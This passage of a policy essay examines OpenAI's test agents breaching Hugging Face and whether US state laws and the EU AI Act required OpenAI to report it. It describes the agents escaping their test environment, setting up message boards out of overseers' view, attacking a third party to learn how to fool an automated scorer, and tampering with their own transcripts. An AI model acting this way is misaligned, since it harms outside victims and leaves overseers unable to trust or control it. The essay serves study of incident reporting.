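OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July led its security staff to one of its own tests, but nothing yet linked that test to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already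 replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in the sequence.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the breach. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the breach the week before, and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't give the date of that discovery, which came six days after the agents' last significant attack on Hugging Face.

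On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem, dated 27 July, and added seven bullet points to its own announcement the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that only OpenAI named Artifactory, the software whose flaw had let the agents reach the internet. The post-mortem had described it in general terms. On 29 July Hugging Face corrected the post-mortem to clarify that the agents had compromised a server left open by a customer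 of the cloud company Modal Labs, not Modal itself. The same day, OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings, and that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, were assessing how the models had behaved.

OpenAI disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had breached its own systems before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The two longest accounts came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's 37-page technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page report by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, examined what the agents had done and why.

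### Five descriptions of one breach

The two databases drew on news reports and the companies' statements. Software wrote the summary and explanation in the OECD incidents monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, while a human editor handled the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1604*.

| | Harm | Who suffered it | Cause | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
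| **Hugging Face** | Intrusion into production systems, stolen credentials, access to internal data and five customer datasets | Hugging Face and a few of its users | Flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets, and an agent trying to cheat on a test | Events inside OpenAI |
| **OpenAI** | Compromise of Hugging Face's systems and of its own research systems | Hugging Face, OpenAI and some account holders elsewhere | Unknown software flaws and, in later accounts, the models' own misbehaviour | The exact instructions to the agents; the names of some affected organisations |
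| **Wijk and colleagues** | No assessment of damage; the subject is cheating, concealment and collaboration among agents | No assessment | Impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about the scoring, and contact between agents | The extent of the breach, the safeguards, the models' training, OpenAI's response |
| **OECD** | Economic or property harm, and reputational harm | "Business" | Malfunction of an AI system | Exposed data as a type of harm |
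| **AI Incident Database** | Compromised production systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Models operating outside the limits of their test environment | The type and severity of the harm; the Modal customer |

The accounts differ even on whether the agents took customer data. The OECD's summary states that "no customer data was stolen". But the post-mortem's own summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test. OpenAI's technical report adds that one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A researcher counting data thefts would include or exclude this breach depending on which record they used.

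The OECD entry is also inconsistent about the type of harm. It gives disruption of critical infrastructure as the reason the breach counts as an incident, but lists the harm types as economic and reputational. The entry carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view, so these slips matter mainly to people who compile statistics from the monitor without reading the entries.

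The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the two victims. Listing it as a victim is defensible because the agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's report describes that damage in a separate chapter, on the grounds that it didn't contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. A form that allowed only one role per organisation couldn't record OpenAI as both the developer and a victim.

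Like the invented case of the furniture shop, this breach is hard to date because several dates are correct, depending on which event is meant. The AI Incident Database gives 11 July, which its editor inferred from Hugging Face's remark that the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI also dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. The first action that Hugging Face recovered is from 9 July. OpenAI's report says the relevant events began on 8 July, but its history of the agents' misbehaviour goes back to 8 May.

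Hugging Face and the outside investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the commands it had recovered that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of making contact with each other, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

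The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face's security team, which had to repair the same flaws either way. It matters more to a developer trying to prevent a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already had them. Hugging Face could not have settled the question alone, because only OpenAI had the transcripts.

OpenAI's own explanation fell between the two. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the investigators' report, still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but acknowledged that in many cases the agents had kept going after they had the answer because they were worried about the scorer.

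OpenAI wrote in September that it had at first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies, ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). An incident form completed in July would probably have gone into ETSI's security container, and someone would have had to move or copy it in September.

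Security specialists outside the two companies read the breach differently again. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found the techniques mundane but thought it was new for an agent to combine them without supervision. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's claims of state-of-the-art capabilities as marketing until someone independent confirmed them. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer break-ins, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that got out of control.

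The AI Incident Database comes closest to combining these views. Its entry links to twelve reports, including both companies' first statements and a *New York Times* story about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about security months earlier. But it leaves out the three most detailed accounts: Hugging Face's post-mortem, OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' report.

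### What the companies exchanged

The conversation between the companies on 20 July is a clear example of a trading zone. Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and OpenAI a test that had gone wrong, but both could see that the credentials matched and what the match implied, so they didn't need to agree on which of these it was. Rival physicists had used Kaufmann's photographic plates in the same way.

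Both companies had security teams, which already shared a contact language. This helped them exchange information without a special form or a definition of an AI incident.

Hugging Face learned who the intruder was and got help understanding the part of the attack that happened on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also later admitted it to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets approved defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it had first tried commercial models from Anthropic, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

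OpenAI got confirmation of what its agents had done outside its network. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence because, while fighting off the intrusion, it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from the server they were using as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs. OpenAI also got some goodwill. Its announcement presented the two companies as partners and ended by quoting Delangue's thanks for the collaboration.

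JFrog, which makes Artifactory, also benefited. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws that OpenAI's models had found, and the two companies worked together to fix them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff, so other Artifactory users could look up the flaws by number and install the fix. The breach itself has no common number. One database lists it as Incident 1604, and the other lists it under a headline.

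The post-mortem nearly meets Star's requirements for a boundary object. Hugging Face wrote it for its own purposes, OpenAI added what it knew, and Hugging Face revised the shared text when the description of Modal's role proved misleading. The companies then went back to writing separate accounts.

So this was a working trading zone, but a narrow one that covered the technical facts and lasted a couple of weeks. It is also weak evidence that competitors will share, because OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and the two companies' businesses overlap only in part. Each held evidence that the other needed, and either could have caught a false statement by the other by checking its own logs. A regulator who receives a form from a developer has no evidence that the developer needs and no logs of its own to check the form against.

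### The warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

The two companies shared information with each other better than OpenAI's own teams did. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up on a company server to leave each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert also found a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

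On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team found that someone or something had taken control of it. The team closed the flaw, cancelled the agents' credentials and told JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents built a new message board by a different method.

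The security team had treated the event as a compromised server and repaired it. A developer studying the models' behaviour would have asked whether the models would repeat what they had done. Apparently nobody who could stop the tests considered both the compromised server and the risk of a repeat. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a test, and its monitoring now alerts both researchers and security engineers.

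These teams had the same employer, no competitors to fear and access to the same evidence, but the information still didn't get through. A common record might have helped even if nobody outside the company read it, provided it covered both the compromised server and the models' behaviour.

### Did it matter that the victim published first?

The private exchange probably didn't depend on Hugging Face's announcement. The alert of 19 July came from activity on OpenAI's own systems. Once OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face's credentials, they had good reason to get in touch, and Hugging Face would have recognised the credentials whether or not it had told the public.

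By 21 July the breach was in the news, law enforcement knew about it, and Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so keeping quiet would have been risky for OpenAI. The commentator thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing the incident quickly once it knew, but adds that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities.

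The server compromise of late June and early July involved the same test as the Hugging Face breach but had no outside victim. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July but didn't tell the public what its agents had done until the Black Hat talk a month later. This doesn't prove that it meant to hide the episode, since its own leaders hadn't understood it. Still, the Hugging Face breach, whose victim had spoken up, reached the public within days.

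Among the other affected organisations, too, the public learned most about those that chose to speak. In its July update, OpenAI wrote that the agents had used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Modal's involvement became public when one of its executives spoke to Reuters. In its August report, OpenAI names Modal but still calls another service "Organization 1". That organisation may have asked for anonymity, and there are good reasons to grant it to a victim.

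### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to look at more data. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period for them to study, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The period leaves out the message boards of May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

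The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had responded.

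OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the investigators' private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

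Within these limits, the investigators had considerable access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nine of its researchers also answered questions. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

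The text was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In online discussions of the report, critics objected that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had picked the dates, narrowed the questions and kept the right to edit, yet could still call the result independent. They also pointed out that the investigators would need OpenAI's goodwill to get access again. One critic wanted a neutral body with the kind of access the NTSB has after a plane crash.

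The investigators had anticipated much of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They concede that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back when their first sets of data proved incomplete. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, when it was actually the name of a leading agent.

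The reply is fairly convincing on the questions Wijk and colleagues were allowed to answer. A report written to please OpenAI would hardly have contradicted the company's account of the motive or described agents tampering with their own transcripts. But the reply doesn't address the choice of questions. Those left out, such as whether the safeguards were adequate and why staff missed the warnings, are the ones a court or regulator would be most likely to ask. OpenAI admits failures on both points in its own report, but no outsider has checked that part of the story as Wijk and colleagues checked the agents' behaviour.

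The report does list what the investigators didn't examine, whereas Cruise's first reports didn't indicate that anything was missing. METR has since called for outside investigators to have much broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own staff had less access than this in August.

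On 25 September, researchers at Parse, another outside group, published a technical reconstruction of the attack, according to the AI Incident Database. They apparently based it on traces the agents had left behind. The database's notes also mention nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created during the attack. OpenAI responded that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. Outsiders could establish part of what happened without relying on OpenAI's account because the agents had gone onto the public internet. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, as they did in June, they would have left far fewer traces for others to find.

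## The same breach under California and EU law

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. A government can demand answers that a company would rather not give, but it is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face. California's law applies to models that a company uses only internally, but very few kinds of event count as incidents under it. The EU's law covers less extreme harm, but may not apply to a model before its release.

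### What counts as a critical safety incident

California was the first of three US states to make frontier developers report incidents to the government, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. There are four categories:

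1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

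A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

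The first three categories require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most powerful model, the company would have nothing to report under the first category until somebody was hurt. SB 53 also has a slightly wider definition, under which a theft that leads to property damage is enough. But that definition is in the law's whistleblower section, where it helps determine which employees are protected, and it doesn't affect what companies must report.

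The three laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. Details of the Illinois law come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
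|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
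| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Its penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty section doesn't cover them. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum fine of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

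*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Testing the breach against the fourth category

The first three categories do not apply, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena therefore focus on the fourth, which they divide into three elements.

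For the incident to qualify, the model must have deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish a task. In August, outside investigators reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and that some had tampered with their own transcripts. These findings made deception much easier to argue. A lawyer for OpenAI could still reply that a scorer only grades a test and is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring", but that argument would be harder to make about the transcripts.

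The deception must also have taken place outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running a test at the time, with some safeguards off, to measure hacking skills in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, since as far as they know nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. The behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, which the test wasn't designed to elicit, so OpenAI's case looks weak if it argues that a test of hacking skills is bound to elicit hacking.

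Arnold and Llerena think the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They consider this breach far from an event that kills 50 people, and note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. However, the agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The breach fell short of that definition only in scale. The statute doesn't specify a baseline from which the risk must have increased, or how large an increase is "material", so lawyers could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

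All three elements have to be present, so doubts about each one combine to lower the chance that a company has to report. If the company's lawyer thought each element had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, that chance would be only about 34%.

California officials decided that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their reading of the statute is reasonable, though less obviously right since the August report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto a broader bill, SB 1047, and later sign the narrower one.

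SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so perhaps Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself. But when it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had broken in, let alone whether they had deceived their developer. Often only the developer can recognise an incident in the fourth category, and the developer would also have to explain the incident to the state.

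### What California would have learned from a report

If OpenAI had decided that the breach qualified, its report under SB 53 would have needed four items: the date, the reasons the event qualified as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four. A company could satisfy the third item with one sentence, such as "Models in an internal test left their test environment and gained access to another company's systems."

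Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen anything similar before, how quickly it told the affected companies, and when it will restart the tests and with what safeguards. OpenAI and the outside investigators answered many of these questions in August, including the one about earlier warnings. They did so voluntarily, though, and a report with only the four required items could have left out almost all of this information.

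The second item also gives companies a reason not to report. A company can give a date without conceding anything, but to explain why the event qualifies under the fourth category, it must argue that its own model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. A cautious lawyer would want to be very sure before signing that, and the form has no obvious place to say that the company doesn't know yet.

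A developer that learns more after filing its report may amend it, but doesn't have to. OpenAI later changed its explanation of the breach, so a report written in July could have stayed in the state's files uncorrected.

California's Office of Emergency Services could perhaps add fields from the OECD's list or the coming ISO standard to its reporting form, because SB 53 lists what the form must include and doesn't expressly forbid other questions. But the extra fields would be useful only for events that a company reports.

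Few people would see the reports. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws, and Illinois allows certain reports to be exempted, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The public would get anonymised, aggregated summaries, which California must produce from 2027 and the other two states from 2028. In California and New York, the summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary of one or two incidents will either identify the company or be too vague for readers to learn much from it.

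Confidential reports can still be useful if they reach people who can act on them. California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the law does not list those summaries among the documents the state may share. New York allows its office to share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like California's confusing, because the federal government, which would have to deal with a serious national security threat, may need such risk assessments most.

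### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident". According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*, this means an incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious damage to health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
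- a violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as one that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. The company that provides the system reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It normally has up to 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 for certain very severe or widespread cases, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies. The company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

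The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as both an early warning system and a way to hold companies accountable, two aims that Wei and Heim found reporting systems rarely achieve together. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that, under the draft, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough to trigger the duty. For example, if a system gives a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor's later decision harms the patient, the provider must report the incident. The European Commission also wants its approach to fit with the OECD's common reporting framework, so a shared set of fields could eventually serve both.

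OpenAI's test didn't involve loans or patients, so the relevant duty is in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", though the article doesn't set a number of days. The report must also cover possible corrective measures, which California's four items don't include.

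In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is a small but sensible difference from California, where the company has to argue that its case qualifies.

Even so, the breach of Hugging Face may not have been a serious incident. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. That leaves damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. The agents stole credentials and opened five customer datasets, and someone would have to decide whether that damage was serious or whether exposing the data violated anyone's rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article written as the Act was being completed, questioned how anyone could apply the threshold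 for "serious" uniformly.

The uncertainty has affected reporting in practice. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. It adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

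### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the EU about the breach of Hugging Face, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes. Legal experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters also reads Article 55 as covering only providers of models already on the market.

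An analysis published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A laboratory could therefore argue that it has no duty to report what an unreleased model does.

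Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

Their side of the argument could be stronger if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, because the exemption for testing before release should then not cover what it did. It was one of two models the agents ran on, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other as unreleased. OpenAI had turned off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, but a classifier is a separate filter, so turning it off doesn't obviously make a released model an unreleased one. On this reading, whether a company must report such a breach to the EU depends on which models it happens to include in a test. If only the unreleased model had escaped, the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same, but the duty to report would have been much more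 doubtful.

This would be an odd result, because outsiders know least about the unreleased model. Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and ordinary ones.

The Commission has acted while the experts still disagree. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, after the breach. By the end of that month it had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer. The AI Office had decided that the two companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Sends Information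 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests included questions about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

A request for information lets the regulator ask about an event without first showing that it was a serious incident. The US road safety agency used the same approach when it asked Tesla for more data on crashes the company had already reported. But a regulator can only ask about events it has heard of, and some experts doubt that the AI Act applies to these cases.

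### Answering before the facts are known

The word "incident" helps people cooperate because it is vague. In July, Hugging Face's security team, OpenAI's researchers and officials in Brussels could all call the breach an incident and mean slightly different things. Legislators can't leave the word that vague, because a company needs to know whether it will be fined for not reporting. They therefore turn it into a yes-or-no question. Star warned that successful boundary objects tend to become standards in much the same way.

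When an event falls below the legal threshold, the authorities receive no report of it, so they can't tell how many such events there were or whether they are becoming more common. An incident form at least records an unusual event under "other", where someone can count it later.

The developer also has to answer very early. OpenAI linked its test to Hugging Face on 20 July. If that was the day it "discovered" a critical safety incident, California's 15 days would have run out on 4 August. The best public evidence that the agents had been deceiving their developer came out on 26 August. OpenAI already had the transcripts, but there were too many to read quickly. As Arnold and Llerena argue, the purpose of incident reporting is to produce this information, "not to require that it be known before a report is ever sent".

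New York and Illinois slightly reduce the problem. Their deadline can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so a company can't wait until it is certain. But it still needs a reasonable belief both that its model was deceptive and that the event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't make those judgements easier.

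The order on driverless-car crashes avoids this difficulty because a company only has to check whether the system was on shortly before impact, not whether the software caused the crash. A comparable rule for AI might require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. OpenAI could have answered whether that had happened on 20 July. Such a rule would miss other dangers and catch some trivial events, but people with very different ideas of harm could apply it in the same way.

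Because the three US states share a definition, a developer can assess an event once and use the answer in all of them, which saves work and avoids contradictory reports. But all three states will miss the same events. Overlapping systems help most when they have different sources, as with reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The three states use one definition and rely mainly on the same few companies, so their systems won't add much to each other.

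### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI's September policy brief recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in the US states and the EU. Two would extend the rules to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

The compromise of OpenAI's own server in early July shows what this could achieve. The security team found it on 4 July, five days before the first known action against Hugging Face, and no outsider had been harmed. A state office probably couldn't have read a report and stopped the tests in time, but preparing one might have helped OpenAI itself. Someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server, at a time when the leaders of the response didn't yet know that the agents had been communicating.

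The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a large developer might have thousands to report, and the important ones would be hard to find. NIST, which has far more experience with such lists than any state has with AI incidents, has had to stop analysing every software flaw.

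Arnold and Llerena would narrow reporting to the events most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. These criteria are better than the present ones because a developer usually knows early on what it had expected. But they still require judgement, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could claim that nothing its models did was a surprise.

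They also propose different reports for different events. The most severe would need a rapid response. For many others, including the breach of Hugging Face, a fuller report could wait until the company has dealt with the immediate problem. A company might send a simple notice first. For unreleased models, regular reports could replace some of the one-off ones. METR has argued that this would also reduce the temptation to rush assessments before a release.

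Reporting duties can also put careful testers at a disadvantage. A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that doesn't, much as a carmaker with good crash data has more crashes to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by testing less. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some results, which would protect developers from bad publicity but remove details that a security team elsewhere might need.

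Küsters proposes a more limited change in the EU, where the Commission would explain how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release tests. It could do so in its code of practice or in guidance on Article 55, or by creating a separate reporting channel. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but companies could still argue that it goes beyond what the Act allows.

### Investigators and evidence

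GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the state laws nor the EU rules now require. An investigator appointed under a law requiring an investigation would not have needed OpenAI's agreement on which dates and questions to study, and could have examined the missed warnings and whether the safeguards were adequate.

"Sufficiently serious" is also a threshold, but officials would apply it instead of the developer, and only after a first report, when they know more. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division, with a wide definition for brief reports and the narrower categories in today's laws for more demanding disclosures. This seems the most promising way to keep the first report easy to file without giving up the details.

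It is unclear whether any government has the staff to carry out such investigations. Küsters leaves open whether the EU's AI Office, with its current powers and resources, could do a job like that of aviation accident investigators. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors. These may be the same few organisations that now depend on developers' goodwill, although a legal right of access would reduce that dependence.

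GovAI recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent is acting, and rules on what data developers must preserve. These less prominent recommendations might help as much as the larger ones. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI at once. Preserved data would let investigators look into questions that nobody thought to ask in the first week.

The last of the seven recommendations would require developers to plan how to fix their failures after an investigation. Someone would check that they had done so, and the rest of the industry would learn the lessons. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely.

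### Safe harbours

GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. In a safe harbour, the government promises to shield companies that report honestly from certain legal consequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". It also suggests that developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A company would then lose money by staying silent, even if nobody found out about a particular incident.

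The difficult question is how far the protection should go. If a company's report can't be used against it, but victims can still sue over the event using other evidence, the company has less reason to hide things and the victims lose little. If the protection also covers the event, a company that injures people could escape responsibility by filing a report. The waiver for pilots who report to NASA doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and an AI safe harbour could similarly protect reports of near misses fully and reports of actual harm only in part.

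A safe harbour might also make the present arrangement fairer. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed documents and then received requests for more, but the Commission had also written to many other providers, so this is not clear evidence that it singled out companies for being candid. A safe harbour also could not stop customers and competitors from reading what a company publishes.

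### Who can change the definitions

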